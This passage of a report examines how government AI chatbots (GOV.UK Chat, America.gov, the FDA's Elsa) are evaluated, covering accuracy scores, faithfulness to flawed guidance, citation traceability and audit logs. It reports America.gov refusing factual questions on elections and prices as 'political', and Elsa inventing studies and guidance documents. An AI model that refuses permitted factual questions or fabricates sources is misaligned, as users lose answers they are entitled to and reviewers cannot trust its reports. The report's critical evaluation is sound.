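However, the scores look too high for answers this long. If each fact could support only one claim, Claude 4.5 Haiku's score of 0.87 with 17 surplus claims would require expected answers with roughly 57 facts each, but they average only about 500 characters. Either the model's claims repeated or subdivided the same facts, which the formula does not penalise, or the judge accepted claims that the expected answer did not support. The scores may still rank the models roughly, but a score of 0.87 does not mean that 87% of what a model wrote was true.

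The expected answers have faults too. One example in the paper says an employer will get a refund within 3 weeks, "but it can take up to 10 days" with bank details, even though 10 days is shorter than 3 weeks. A model that gave the correct times could lose marks. As with marking against a single chunk, a claim that goes beyond the expected answer may still have support elsewhere on GOV.UK.

The researchers then showed the models three sample answers to encourage a plainer style. Six models made fewer claims, and five of those six scored slightly lower, by 0.01 to 0.05. The Open Data Institute takes this as a sign that models do not put GOV.UK ahead of other sources, but the experiment cannot really show that, because the models answered from memory and had no sources to choose between. It does suggest that making a general chatbot briefer will not by itself make it keep to official guidance.

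Asking each question once also misses day-to-day changes in the answers. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but some presented old policy as current, and several models gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Consistency is one of GOV.UK Chat's six criteria, and a published consistency score would be useful.

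### Results since release

The Government Digital Service team reported "the same level of performance" in the seven weeks after the March release as in the recent pilot (*Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026). National Technology News' *UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot* took this to mean that accuracy matched the 90% benchmark. That is a fair guess, but the announcement gave no accuracy figure, and the team appears not to have published one since. Lloyd, answering for the government in the House of Lords in March, cited "structured user testing and independent evaluation" but did not name the evaluator (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

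The public evidence on individual answers therefore comes mostly from outsiders. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, a charity, asked the tool common tax questions in May 2026. The group's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes three of the answers in detail.

| Question | The tool's answer | The charity's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does someone with £5,000 of bank interest need to do a tax return? | The sum is below HMRC's £10,000 threshold, but other factors may apply. | Correct and useful |
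| Is capital gains tax due on a house given to a sister? | No. | Wrong, because the law generally treats a gift as a sale at market value, so tax may be due |
| Does someone with a £33,000 pension have to repay the winter fuel payment? | No, followed by a suggestion to check the income threshold. | Potentially misleading, because the £35,000 threshold applies to total taxable income |

The answer about the house is the most serious because it is false and could leave someone with an unexpected tax bill. It is unclear whether the search missed the relevant page or the model got its content wrong. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) notes that the tool does not draw on HMRC's manuals, which might explain some gaps in its tax answers.

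The winter fuel answer shows how a partial answer can mislead. The opening "No" would be wrong for anyone with that pension and more than £2,000 of other taxable income, because they would be over the threshold. The caveat came later, where a hurried reader may miss it. A clarifying question about other income would have settled the matter.

The charity concluded that the tool was less than 90% accurate on tax, but it did not publish a score or the number of questions, and it acknowledged that its sample was much smaller than the government's. Small samples can mislead because even a tool that is right 90% of the time will get at least two questions wrong in about a quarter of ten-question tests. The examples are therefore better evidence of what kinds of error occur than of how often they occur.

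Both results could also be right. If a quarter of all questions were about tax and the tool got 75% of those right, it would need to get only 95% of the rest right to average 90%. Tax has been among the topics most in demand since release, so an accuracy score for tax alone would be more useful to many users than the overall figure.

Other testers had mixed results. The consumer group Which? got a detailed and correct answer about Making Tax Digital, the new online tax reporting system, but the tool repeatedly refused to explain how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate. If the team classes that question as a request for advice, the refusal counts as out of scope and does not lower the 88% answer rate, even though the user gets no answer. National Technology News reported that Dan Neidle, a former tax lawyer, told *The Times* the tool's tax answers were "misleading".

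### The charity's view and the government's

In its press release for the May launch, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, the UK government promised "clear, reliable answers instantly" and presented the tool as a way to avoid calling helplines or reading thousands of pages. It cited research suggesting that the tool could answer up to half of callers' questions. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group advises people to use the tool to find the right page, not as a source of definitive advice. It also advises them to give the tool as much information as possible, read the whole reply, follow the links and keep screenshots.

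DSIT's own record describes the tool as a first step that does not replace official advice, which is closer to the charity's position than to the press release. Users who check the linked pages, as the app advises, still have to read the guidance, so the tool mainly saves them time in finding it. DSIT reports that the tool was faster and easier than browsing GOV.UK but only comparable to using the site's search box.

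That comparison covers speed and ease, but there seems to be no published figure for how often people reach the right answer by searching. If people often misread the guidance, a tool that is right 90% of the time could still be an improvement. The government's description is probably fair for a simple fact such as a deadline, but the charity's advice fits the evidence better for a tax question where one unmentioned source of income can reverse the answer.

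## Whether an answer faithful to guidance is therefore true

GOV.UK Chat's accuracy score and PubHealthBench both measure answers against official guidance. Neither score would fall if the guidance itself were wrong, so a tool could get full marks on both and still mislead people.

One response is that a tool for official guidance has no other standard to meet:

1. The agency is the authorised source on the question.
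2. The tool's task is to report what that source has published.
3. An answer that reports it faithfully is therefore correct.

Following the guidance is a reasonable default. An agency usually has more evidence and more specialists than its chatbot's developers, and a tool that departed from the guidance whenever its model generated a different answer would be harder to check and probably wrong more often. But this argument holds only for some questions.

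### What an agency can settle

An agency can settle some matters by publishing a decision. When UKHSA advises schools to keep a child with measles at home until 4 days after the rash started, that is the official advice because UKHSA published it. Whether the child can still infect classmates on the fifth day depends on the virus, and UKHSA could be wrong about it. An answer faithful to the guidance will therefore state the advice correctly, but anything it repeats about how long the child is infectious is true only if UKHSA is right.

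Regulatory guidance is somewhere in between. It explains how an agency interprets the law. A drug company has good reason to care about the FDA's interpretation, because the FDA decides on its application. But a court can interpret the same law differently. If HMRC's guidance misstated a tax rule, a landlord who received an answer faithful to that guidance could still owe the tax.

### What the reader is asking

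Reporting the source is enough for some questions but not for others. These are three that an American parent might ask:

| Question | What makes an answer right | Is a faithful answer enough? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What does the federal government recommend for a one-year-old? | The current federal schedule | Yes, if the page is current |
| Which vaccines does my child need to start school? | The state's rules | Not if the tool has only federal pages |
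| Is this vaccine safe for my child? | The medical evidence | Only if the page reflects that evidence |

America.gov, the US government's chatbot, promises "simple answers only from official government sources" (Gounder, 2026, *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, CBS News). The site could keep that promise even if the sources were wrong.

On the day of the launch, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, speaking about AI in general, told a summit that it can give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". A second opinion is useful because it comes from someone else, but America.gov's health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs, so they are not an independent check on his department's advice.

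The argument therefore also requires the guidance to be current, correct and applicable to the reader. Suppose a tool reports its passages faithfully in 95% of answers, and 4% of the passages are out of date or mistaken. If the two faults are independent, about 91% of answers will be faithful reports of sound guidance. A perfectly faithful model would raise that to 96%, and fixing the remaining 4% would require someone to correct the guidance.

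### Guidance that is out of date

Axios (2026) reported that in January 2026 the US government cut the number of vaccines it recommends for all children from 17 to 11. A tool that found a page from 2025 would answer "17", which would be faithful to that page but out of date.

If the corpus also contains the newer page, developers can prevent outdated answers by deleting old pages or ranking recent ones higher. The problem is harder to fix when the outdated page is still the agency's latest guidance. UKHSA frequently revises its measles guidelines, and on the day before each revision, a faithful answer repeated text that the agency was about to replace, which no change to the tool could have prevented.

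Tools can add their own delay. *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6* (Lotz, 2026) reports that America.gov stores some answers for up to two hours and reuses them. A two-hour delay could matter for a food recall, though it hardly matters for a vaccination schedule.

It is often hard to tell from an answer alone whether an outdated page caused an error. On launch day, America.gov referred to the sitting president as "former President Donald J. Trump", according to Raw Story's *Trump's ‘woke’ government chatbot sparks mockery hours after launch for 'betraying' him* (2026). That phrase would have been correct on a federal page written between 2021 and early 2025. But a model could also have learned the phrase in training, and the cause is not known.

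### Agencies that disagree

After the changes to federal vaccine advice, many American pediatricians said they could no longer direct families to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, as a trusted source. Brown (2026) reports in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* that some are writing their own advice. A parent may get one list of vaccines from the CDC and another from a local health department or a doctor.

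Sometimes it is clear which source has authority. States decide which vaccines a child needs for school, so the state's page should take precedence on that question. But neither a state nor the CDC can settle what is medically best by announcing it.

The courts may also have to decide who can speak for the agency, so "the authorised source" may itself be in dispute while cases continue. In October 2026 a federal appeals panel heard the administration argue that a lower court was wrong to block Kennedy's appointees from a key vaccine advisory panel. The same week, New York and Vermont joined more than a dozen states challenging Kennedy's vaccine decisions. Both reports appear in a news list kept by Viral Truths, a pro-vaccine website.

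A retrieval system does not account for any of this, so when two agencies disagree, it can rank one agency's passage first just because it uses the parent's words. If the model then writes its answer from that passage, the answer is faithful to one agency and contradicts the other.

A better answer would give both recommendations and explain whom each one covers, but this is possible only if both are in the corpus. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that America.gov draws on about 29,000 government websites. A pediatricians' association is not a government body, so a promise to use only official sources rules out its advice.

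### Guidance whose scientific basis is in dispute

The CDC's website used to state that vaccines do not cause autism. In November 2025 the agency changed the page to suggest that they may, according to Techdirt's *Clown Show* (2025), a hostile commentary. In the new text, the agency argued that the old statement was not evidence-based because studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. The heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" stayed, with an asterisk and a note that it remained under an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee.

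Autism groups condemned the change at once. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network objected that the page now claimed there was some proof of a link and that health officials had ignored it. "These are lies," the group said in a statement quoted in Pain News Network's *New Autism Guidance on CDC Website Angers Health Experts*. The Autism Science Foundation and the Autism Society of America also issued statements against the change.

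The dispute grew in August 2026, when President Trump issued an order on childhood vaccines and blamed the shots for a rise in autism. A week later, Seitz and Armour (2026), in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes*, reported that Kennedy's closed-door research had yet to produce evidence of a link. Kennedy had defended his views on CNN earlier that month. Yandell, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *RFK Jr.'s Falsehood-Filled CNN Interview*, judged several of his claims false, misleading or baseless, including some about the science on autism and vaccination.

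The two sides do not have equally good evidence. Large studies have looked for a link between autism and the MMR vaccine and found none. Studies have not ruled out every possible effect of every infant vaccine, but no study can do that for any medicine. It can only show that any effect is too small to detect. A parent who reads that a link "has not been ruled out" will probably think there is some reason to suspect one. A tool that repeated the page would pass on that impression, and could score full marks for faithfulness, completeness and factual consistency.

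Because the heading was retained, a tool that keeps headings attached to their text could also give the model "Vaccines do not cause autism" directly above text that argues against that claim. Either answer would then have some support in the passage.

A model could use its training, which includes a great deal of medical literature, to correct the guidance. This might work for the guidance on autism, but a model trained before January 2026 might also reject Britain's switch from MMR to MMRV as an error, because it can't reliably distinguish a disputed change from a routine update. Developers therefore have good reason for telling models to ignore their training, although this removes a check on bad guidance.

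It seems safer for the tool to report the dispute. It could state that the CDC changed the page in November 2025, that the earlier version rejected a link between vaccines and autism, and that leading autism groups dispute the new version. The developers would still have to choose which outside bodies to include, and they would need to publish a rule for choosing them, because otherwise the choice becomes another way to slant the answers.

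Gounder, a doctor and epidemiologist, asked America.gov 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other health topics, and found that some answers were right and others were wrong. A test like this is more useful when graders score each answer separately against the cited page and the medical evidence. The developers have to fix the tool if an answer misreports a sound page, but only the agency can fix the problem if the answer accurately repeats an unsound one. In that case, a better model may make things worse by repeating the page more clearly.

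### How America.gov's answers changed

President Trump launched America.gov on 29 September 2026. For now the site only answers questions and links to official pages, but the government plans to let people apply for services through it in 2027. Within hours of the launch, its answers had contradicted several of Trump's claims.

The America.gov chatbot told the Associated Press that official sources did not show that widespread fraud had changed the result of the 2020 election (Weissert, 2026, *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*). In *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, Legum (2026) asked it about Trump's claim that the United States required "72 jabs" for children. It replied that the CDC issues guidance for clinicians and that the country does not require 72 shots. It added that CDC materials had described protection against 14 diseases before age 2. A parent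 would need to know the date of those materials, because they may be older than the cut in January.

Most of these answers seem to have been both faithful and true. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, said the site generally gave evidence-based answers backed by government records, even when they contradicted the administration.

When Legum tested Trump's claim that tens of thousands of farms and ranches went bankrupt under President Biden, the evidence against it was incomplete. It was a count of 139 farm bankruptcies in 2023, which covers one year of a four-year term and only Chapter 12, a type of bankruptcy meant for family farmers. The figure makes the claim look very unlikely but does not give the total.

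The chatbot then began to decline questions it had already answered.

| Time | What users found | Account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tuesday morning | It answered that grocery prices had not fallen sharply since January 2025. | Legum |
| Tuesday, while Trump was still speaking | It declined to discuss the 2020 election, Trump's impeachments or his felony convictions, calling these "political questions". | Weissert |
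| Tuesday afternoon | It refused the question on grocery prices. | Legum |
| Tuesday evening | It answered questions of this kind again. | Legum |
| Wednesday morning | It refused to tell some Axios staff who won in 2020, but told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had. | Lotz |
| Wednesday afternoon | It answered the Axios reporter again. | Lotz |

Reports also conflict on inflation. Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026) cites Daniel Dale, a CNN fact-checker, as saying that on Wednesday the chatbot would no longer answer whether Trump had inherited the worst inflation in history. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that on the same day the chatbot responded to a question from the news agency AFP that official data did not support the claim of "worst inflation ever" under Biden. The two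 questions were worded slightly differently, and Lotz found that a different framing sometimes produced a different response.

In a one-sentence explanation, the White House told Axios that America.gov "will continue to be updated" to give Americans the most accurate and reliable federal information. It did not say whether anyone had changed the chatbot's instructions, who had done so or why. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the site, did not immediately answer Axios's questions about guardrails. The chatbot replied that it could not share its internal instructions.

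The refusals have several possible causes. Someone may have added an instruction or a filter against political questions. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, suggested to Axios that such questions may be borderline under the model's limits on political content, so that it answers or refuses by chance. He also pointed out that the site uses two models, Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok, which may handle the same question differently, and that it reuses stored answers. One chance refusal could therefore look like a policy, because everyone who asked the same question over the next two hours might receive it.

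A deliberate change on Tuesday seems the most likely explanation for the first refusals. They began during the launch event, after the chatbot had already answered a question about the 2020 election, and it gave the same reason for refusing across several topics. Chance or stored answers may better explain Wednesday's mixed results. But the evidence doesn't show for certain what happened or who made any change. Fortune's headline on the Associated Press story blamed the White House, while AFP reported that it was unclear whether the administration had altered the settings.

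A government services site may reasonably avoid political commentary, but a rule against "political questions" can also make a fact unavailable just because a politician has disputed it. The certified result of an election and the price of groceries are official facts, and the chatbot had cited official records for both.

### When naming the source helps

People often suggest that tools should always name their source, for example with "The CDC states that...". This turns a claim about vaccines into a claim about what the CDC says, which is true as long as the page contains it. Some of America.gov's answers already had this form, such as its reply that federal climate-science pages attribute recent warming largely to human greenhouse-gas emissions.

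Attribution works well when the reader wants to know what the guidance says. A drug company asking what the FDA expects, a nurse checking the current schedule and a journalist comparing two agencies all need an accurate report that names its source. They can judge how much weight to give the guidance.

Attributing a statement to an agency works less well for a parent who asks whether a vaccine is safe. The parent wants help with a decision and will probably take the agency's name as a reason to believe the statement, as some early users of GOV.UK Chat did. If the statement is misleading, the attribution makes it more persuasive.

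The agency's name has the opposite effect on readers who distrust the agency. A poll reported by Axios (2025) in October 2025 found that Americans' trust in the CDC and the FDA was declining. Some of these readers may reject "The CDC states that..." even when the advice is sound, such as a warning about a measles outbreak. The attribution can therefore make readers too confident or too suspicious, and it does not tell them how good the evidence is.

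Attribution can also weaken the statement of a plain fact. Saying that "official federal sources do not show" that fraud changed the 2020 result is more cautious than saying that fraud did not change it, although audits and recounts support the stronger claim. When asked whether Trump could run in 2028, the chatbot quoted the constitutional limit of two elections, noted that he had already won two, and added that it was not giving legal advice, but it did not say that he therefore could not be elected again.

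An attributed answer is more useful if it also gives the page's date, says whether the page is a rule, a recommendation or a summary of the science, and mentions any serious disagreement. A tool might tell the parent, "The CDC's page, changed in November 2025, suggests a possible link with autism. Large studies of the MMR vaccine have not found one, and autism groups dispute the change." That is longer than "The CDC states that...", but it addresses what the parent asked.

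### Who can change an answer

Several groups can change what a tool like America.gov tells people, and most of them can do it without touching the model.

| What changes | Who can change it | Possible effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An official page | The agency that publishes it | A new CDC page leads to a new answer on autism |
| The corpus | The site's operators | The page that contradicts a claim is no longer available to the search |
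| The instructions | The site's developers or operators | The model treats election results as political commentary |
| The filters | The site's developers or operators | The tool blocks a question before the model sees it |
| The model | The supplier or the operators | The same passages produce a different answer |

The National Design Studio, a White House team, built America.gov, which the GSA now runs. Federal purchasing rules may also influence how suppliers adjust their models, and companies have objected to "unbiased AI principles" in a proposed GSA contract clause, according to Will (2026), *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

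Developers can also write replies unrelated to the corpus. Stan reports that typing "play Minecraft" into America.gov returns a bureaucratic rewrite of the poem that ends the game. The joke is harmless, but it shows that developers can promise answers "only from official government sources" and still include text written for another purpose.

A change to a public guidance page is easier to see than a change to a chatbot's instructions. When the CDC edited its page on autism, people could compare the new text with the old, and the Autistic Self Advocacy Network objected the next day. A change to a chatbot's instructions leaves no public text to compare. Users can see only that an answer has changed, and they may not notice unless they have asked the same question before.

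An undisclosed change is a problem even when it improves the answers. Suppose the GOV.UK Chat team quietly fixed the wrong answer on capital gains tax that the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group found. New users would benefit, but someone who had already given a house to a sister, relying on the old answer, would have no reason to ask again. A notice of the correction could alert that person before the tax bill arrived.

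Undisclosed changes also make tests harder to interpret. Gounder's 37 questions and Dale's fact checks show how a tool answered at a particular time. If someone then changes its instructions, the results may no longer apply, and a second tester who gets different answers cannot tell whether the first made a mistake. This is true whether the change favours the president or his critics.

An operator can publish the date of a change to a safety filter, the topics it affects and the reason for it without publishing the filter's exact wording, which there is a case for withholding because it can help people get around the filter. Users of America.gov could have learned from a two-line notice on 29 September whether the site had a new rule on political questions or was malfunctioning. Full version records would also let users find out which documents and settings produced a particular answer.

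## Tracing an answer to its source

Traceability is the ability to follow each claim in an answer back to the passage, document and version that supports it. A link under an answer may provide all or almost none of this, and a reader cannot tell which without opening it.

### Five levels of traceability

Suppose an FDA assessor asks a tool for the recommended adult starting dose of WAKIX, a narcolepsy drug. The tool answers "8.9 mg once daily" and cites a source. *FDARxBench* (Xiong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) quotes the same dose from the drug's label, the long official document for prescribers. The dose is right, but the citation can still fail in several ways.

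| Level | What holds | How the next level can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The document exists | The link opens a real FDA label. | The label is for another drug. |
| It is the right document | The link opens the WAKIX label. | The cited section lists side effects and gives no dose. |
| The passage supports the claim | The cited section gives 8.9 mg for adults. | The section comes from a version that the FDA has since replaced. |
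| The passage was in force | The section was current when the tool answered. | Nobody saved the version, the model or the instructions, so an auditor cannot work out how the tool got its answer. |
| Someone can reconstruct the answer | The log contains all of these. | The answer may still be incomplete, or the label itself may be wrong. |

The dose is the same in every row, so a test that marks only the dose would miss all these failures.

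Software can easily check whether a cited document exists, but a person or another model has to judge whether a passage supports a claim, and either can be wrong. Reconstructing how the tool produced an answer requires records that the operator saved at the time.

Which version of the guidance applies depends on the question. A nurse checking today's vaccination schedule needs the newest page, but a landlord completing a return for an earlier tax year needs the rules for that year.

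Even a change of wording can make a citation hard to check. The FDA (2026) announced in November that an executive order directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" on websites and in policy documents. Someone who searches for an exact quotation from October may now find nothing, although the advice is the same. A dated copy of the old page would let them check the quotation.

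### Elsa and forced citations

The best-known case of an official relying on citations as a guarantee involves Elsa, the FDA's internal tool. The FDA released Elsa to all staff in June 2025 to help with reading, writing and summarising, and with tasks such as comparing drug labels.

The first reports on Elsa were mixed. *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) draws on interviews with several anonymous FDA officials. One reviewer uploaded test reports, asked Elsa about them and found "only two minor mistakes" in the replies. When two senior officials asked who ran the agency, Elsa named a commissioner who had already left. Its knowledge stopped at April 2024, and it displayed a warning that it could make mistakes.

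Later that month Jeremy Walsh, then the FDA's chief AI officer, told a conference that Elsa "forces citations" when staff work on documents. "It can't hallucinate," he said, according to RAPS's *FDA* (2025), a news story from a society for regulatory professionals. He then narrowed the claim, telling the society's reporter that Elsa could not hallucinate when staff used it with document libraries and it had to cite them, but that without the libraries it could, like any other large language model.

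In July CNN reported that Elsa had invented studies and misrepresented real ones. Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025) attributes this to three unnamed employees. One source told CNN that anything staff lacked time to double-check was "unreliable". HHS, the FDA's parent department, replied that CNN had relied on "disgruntled former employees" and on people who had never used the current version.

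Another anonymous reviewer gave a similar account in NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*. The reviewer had stopped using Elsa to draft letters citing FDA guidance because it made up guidance documents. One invented quotation was so believable that colleagues searched the agency's network for its source, though the reviewer heard this secondhand from those colleagues. Another unnamed employee asked for a link to part of a statute and got a broken one.

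Walsh conceded to CNN that Elsa "could potentially hallucinate", according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system*. Futurism also attributes the remark to Walsh, but Gizmodo attributes it to Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner. An HHS spokesperson told NOTUS that such models "inherently hallucinate". Officials therefore accept that Elsa can hallucinate, but only anonymous staff have given evidence of particular cases.

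These accounts may all be true. The news stories do not establish whether the staff who received invented sources were using a document library. If they were not, their experience fits Walsh's narrower claim.

The narrower claim is also too strong, because software that takes its citations from a fixed library can guarantee only that the cited document exists. The model can still misread the document or cite the wrong part of it, so the passage may not support the sentence. Even the satisfied reviewer found two mistakes, though these may have come from the model's outdated knowledge of technical standards rather than from the uploaded reports.

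Elsa has since switched from Anthropic's Claude to Google's Gemini. HHS cut off its employees' access to Claude in March 2026, after President Trump declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", according to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*. In May the FDA launched Elsa 4.0 and began connecting it to HALO, a new platform that combines more than 40 of the agency's data sources. Staff used to upload documents to each chat, but Walsh said Elsa now "sits on top of our data".

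Letting Elsa search files across the agency should reduce the number of invented sources, because the model can rely less on memory. But it probably increases the risk that Elsa will use a real document that is the wrong one. A reviewer who uploads one test report knows what Elsa is reading, whereas an agency-wide search could return a similar report on another company's product. Athni (2026), in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*, warns that retrieval errors can now spread through a review instead of affecting a single query.

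The FDA says its experts verify all of Elsa's inputs and outputs, but its announcement does not include the number of errors they find. *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* (2026), a note by the law firm Hogan Lovells, still describes the extent of false citations as unclear.

### How to measure citation support

Two measures would make a claim like Walsh's testable:

citation recall = claims that their citations support / all claims in the answer

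citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations in the answer

Suppose an answer about WAKIX makes four claims and gives six citations. Three of the citations each support a different claim, and the other three don't support any. Citation recall is 75% and citation precision is 50%.

A developer needs to measure both citation precision and recall because it is easy to improve one while making the other worse. A tool that attaches ten links to every sentence will probably have high recall, but the reader has to open many useless pages. Precision can be perfect if the tool cites a source only for its safest sentence, even though the rest of the answer is unsupported.

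Both measures weight all claims equally, so an unsupported dose counts no more than an unsupported brand name. They also don't count omissions, such as a missing warning, because they cover only the claims an answer makes.

Someone also has to judge whether each cited passage supports its claim, which is slow for people and unreliable with some model graders. A method that takes less work is to record which passages contain the answer to each test question, then count how often the tool cites them.

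### What FDARxBench found

Xiong and colleagues, who include FDA staff, used this cheaper method. They took 700 prescription drug labels, cut them into passages and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write most of the questions. FDA experts commented on 50 early examples, and the team turned their comments into criteria for filtering the rest. The benchmark has more than 17,000 questions of three types:

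- **Factual** questions need one section of a label, as with the starting dose of WAKIX.
- **Multi-hop** questions need two sections. One asks how the peak blood level of a stimulant after a 10 mg dose compares with the strength of the solution, which is an odd thing to compare.
- **Refusal** questions mention something that appears nowhere in the label, so the right response is to decline.

The researchers put the factual and multi-hop questions to ten models, with three different amounts of help. These are the average shares of correct answers:

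| What the model received | Factual | Multi-hop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The question only | 22% | 34% |
| The whole label | 53% | 40% |
| Only the passages used to write the question | 79% | 74% |

The models did much better when given the right passages than when given the whole label, which contains those passages. So finding the evidence seems to be a bigger problem than understanding it. The gap may overstate the difficulty of finding evidence, because some models declined to answer questions that the label does answer.

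The grading model may also be too strict. On 19 factual answers that people also graded, it failed a third of those they accepted and passed none of those they rejected. The sample is too small to use for correcting the scores.

When given the whole label, the models also had to cite the passages they used. The citation score, F1, combines precision and recall in the same way as the CitizenQuery score. If the answer is in passages A and B and a model cites B and C, half its citations are right and it has cited half of the right passages, so its F1 is 0.5. The best models scored 0.53 on factual questions and 0.46 on multi-hop ones.

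These scores can count valid citations as wrong, so they do not mean that about half the citations were false. Labels often repeat key facts, and a dose may appear in both the opening summary and the dosing section. A model that cites one when the answer key lists the other gets no credit, although the reader would find the right dose. A model can also get credit for citing the expected passage while misreporting its contents.

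On multi-hop questions, GPT-4o-mini answered more questions correctly than Claude Opus 4.6 (46% versus 43%) but had a lower citation score (0.38 versus 0.46). An agency that needs traceable answers should therefore test citations separately from correctness.

Xiong and colleagues also tested search methods on their own. Keyword search ranked 56% of the right passages for factual questions first, compared with 42% for a small embedding model. On British public health guidance, the best embedding models beat keyword search, but they were much larger. Labels also use fixed headings and exact drug names, which suit keyword search.

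### Selecting sentences instead of rewriting them

Another way to make an answer traceable is to copy it directly from the source instead of having the model write it. In *SafeLLM*, Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical guidelines for clinicians. In their main method, a model first picks one guideline from a list. Software numbers the lines of that guideline, and the model returns the numbers of the lines that answer the question. The software then copies those lines into the answer.

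The model never writes the text the user sees, so it cannot invent a sentence or change "may" to "must". It can still choose the wrong lines or the wrong guideline. The instructions require it to pick the closest guideline even when none fits, so a question the collection does not cover would still produce genuine quotations.

The researchers used three sets of questions:

- 96 questions on short acute-care guidelines from University College London Hospital
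- 50 questions on longer guidelines from Somerset, mostly about cancer
- 500 model-written questions on national guidelines from NICE, the body that sets clinical guidance for England

Three clinicians who co-wrote the paper rated answers to the 96 London questions. They compared line selection with a "Safety" method, in which the model was instructed to copy the smallest set of sentences that answered the question and to include anything critical to safety. Both methods used GPT-OSS-120B.

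| Rating | Line selection | Safety method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Just right | 62.5% | 51.0% |
| Minor omission | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Major omission | 0% | 16.7% |
| Minor addition | 22.9% | 12.5% |
| Major addition | 6.2% | 1.0% |

Line selection left out much less, but this could be mostly because of its prompt rather than the numbered lines. That prompt included instructions to select as many relevant lines as possible and to include any whose relevance was uncertain, while the Safety prompt included an instruction to select as little as possible. A fair test would use the same instruction for both methods.

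Zero major omissions in 96 answers is a good result, though the true rate could still be about 3%. But the clinicians also rated four of the line-selection answers as irrelevant, and an irrelevant answer would seem to omit everything the doctor needed. They may have counted these as additions instead of omissions.

Including more lines makes answers longer. On the London guidelines, line selection returned an average of 109 words, compared with 39 in the reference answers. On the full NICE guidelines, GPT-5-mini returned 441 words per answer, compared with 28 in the reference answers. At that length, the doctor has to search the answer for the relevant line, which the tool was supposed to find.

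### How an exact quotation can mislead

An answer made only of exact quotations can mislead by omission. When asked how to treat pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart, the Safety method returned the main treatment but left out the advice on side effects, the cardiology follow-up and the stomach-protecting medicine that the guideline pairs with the treatment. Every sentence in the answer was faithful to the guideline, and it would score perfectly on citation precision and recall, but a doctor who relied on it could leave a patient without the protective medicine.

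A quotation can also omit the conditions under which the advice applies. "Initiate WAKIX at 8.9 mg once daily" is safe advice under the heading "Adult Patients", but a reader could apply it to a child if the tool copies the sentence without the heading. In another case from SafeLLM, the copied lines on when to discharge a patient with a kidney stone left out the criteria on the stone's size and position, which were in a separate table.

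Readers may be less likely to suspect an omission in a quotation than in a paraphrase, because the quoted wording is plainly official. The tool can partly fix this by automatically copying the heading and any linked exceptions, and by showing the quoted lines in place on the page, with the surrounding text visible.

### Whether anyone opens the links

A common objection to citations is that few readers open them. Neither the Government Digital Service nor the FDA seems to have published how often users of GOV.UK Chat or Elsa do. Anecdotes from the FDA are mixed. One reviewer checked Elsa's replies against the test reports, and others went looking for guidance it had invented. But Makary promoted the tool by quoting a reviewer whose work had fallen from two or three days to six minutes, which leaves little time for reading sources.

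Suppose the objection is right and only 2% of readers open a link. If a tool gives 10,000 answers a week and 5% cite a source that does not support the claim, 500 readers get a bad citation and about 10 of them open it. The links would do almost nothing to protect individual readers.

The same links are much more useful to an auditor. An auditor who opens the sources of 400 randomly chosen answers would find about 20 bad citations, and could estimate from them that the true rate is between roughly 3% and 8%. The auditor could then look for a pattern, such as a page that the search often returns in place of the right one, and the developers could fix it for all readers, including those who never open a link.

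Links also save staff time. An FDA reviewer who has to check a dose anyway can do so in seconds if the link opens the right passage, but may need much longer if it opens the first page of a long label. An invented source takes up even more time, because staff can search at length before concluding that it does not exist.

### What a log has to keep

An auditor who looks into an answer months later needs more than its links. A useful log would contain:

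- the question, with the date and time
- the passages that the search returned and the ones that the answer cited, each with its version
- the model's name and version, its instructions and the settings of any filters
- the answer exactly as the user saw it
- for staff tools, who checked the answer and what they changed

The log has to include the answer because asking the question again may produce a different one. Elsa has moved from Claude to Gemini, so an auditor who now asks it a question from 2025 would get an answer from a different model with access to different data. An undisclosed change to a chatbot's instructions, as may have happened at America.gov, causes the same problem on a smaller scale.

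Chew and Yang (2026), in *FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini*, point out that the FDA could review one drug application partly with each model. If the two analyses conflicted, the company could use the inconsistency to challenge the decision in court. They do not cite a case in which this has happened. Chew and Yang, who work for a law firm and its consulting arm, advise drug companies to keep their own logs and to ask the FDA which model it used. A log that named the model would show which one the FDA used.

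Logs can also disappear when the supplier changes. A second article by Chew and Yang, *Elsa's AI Model Migration* (2026), warns that the default rules for storing questions and answers may change with the model. Axios reported that the FDA had built Elsa in Amazon's government cloud, but by May 2026 the agency was describing it as a Google Cloud system. The FDA does not appear to have said publicly what Elsa's logs contain or whether the older ones survived.

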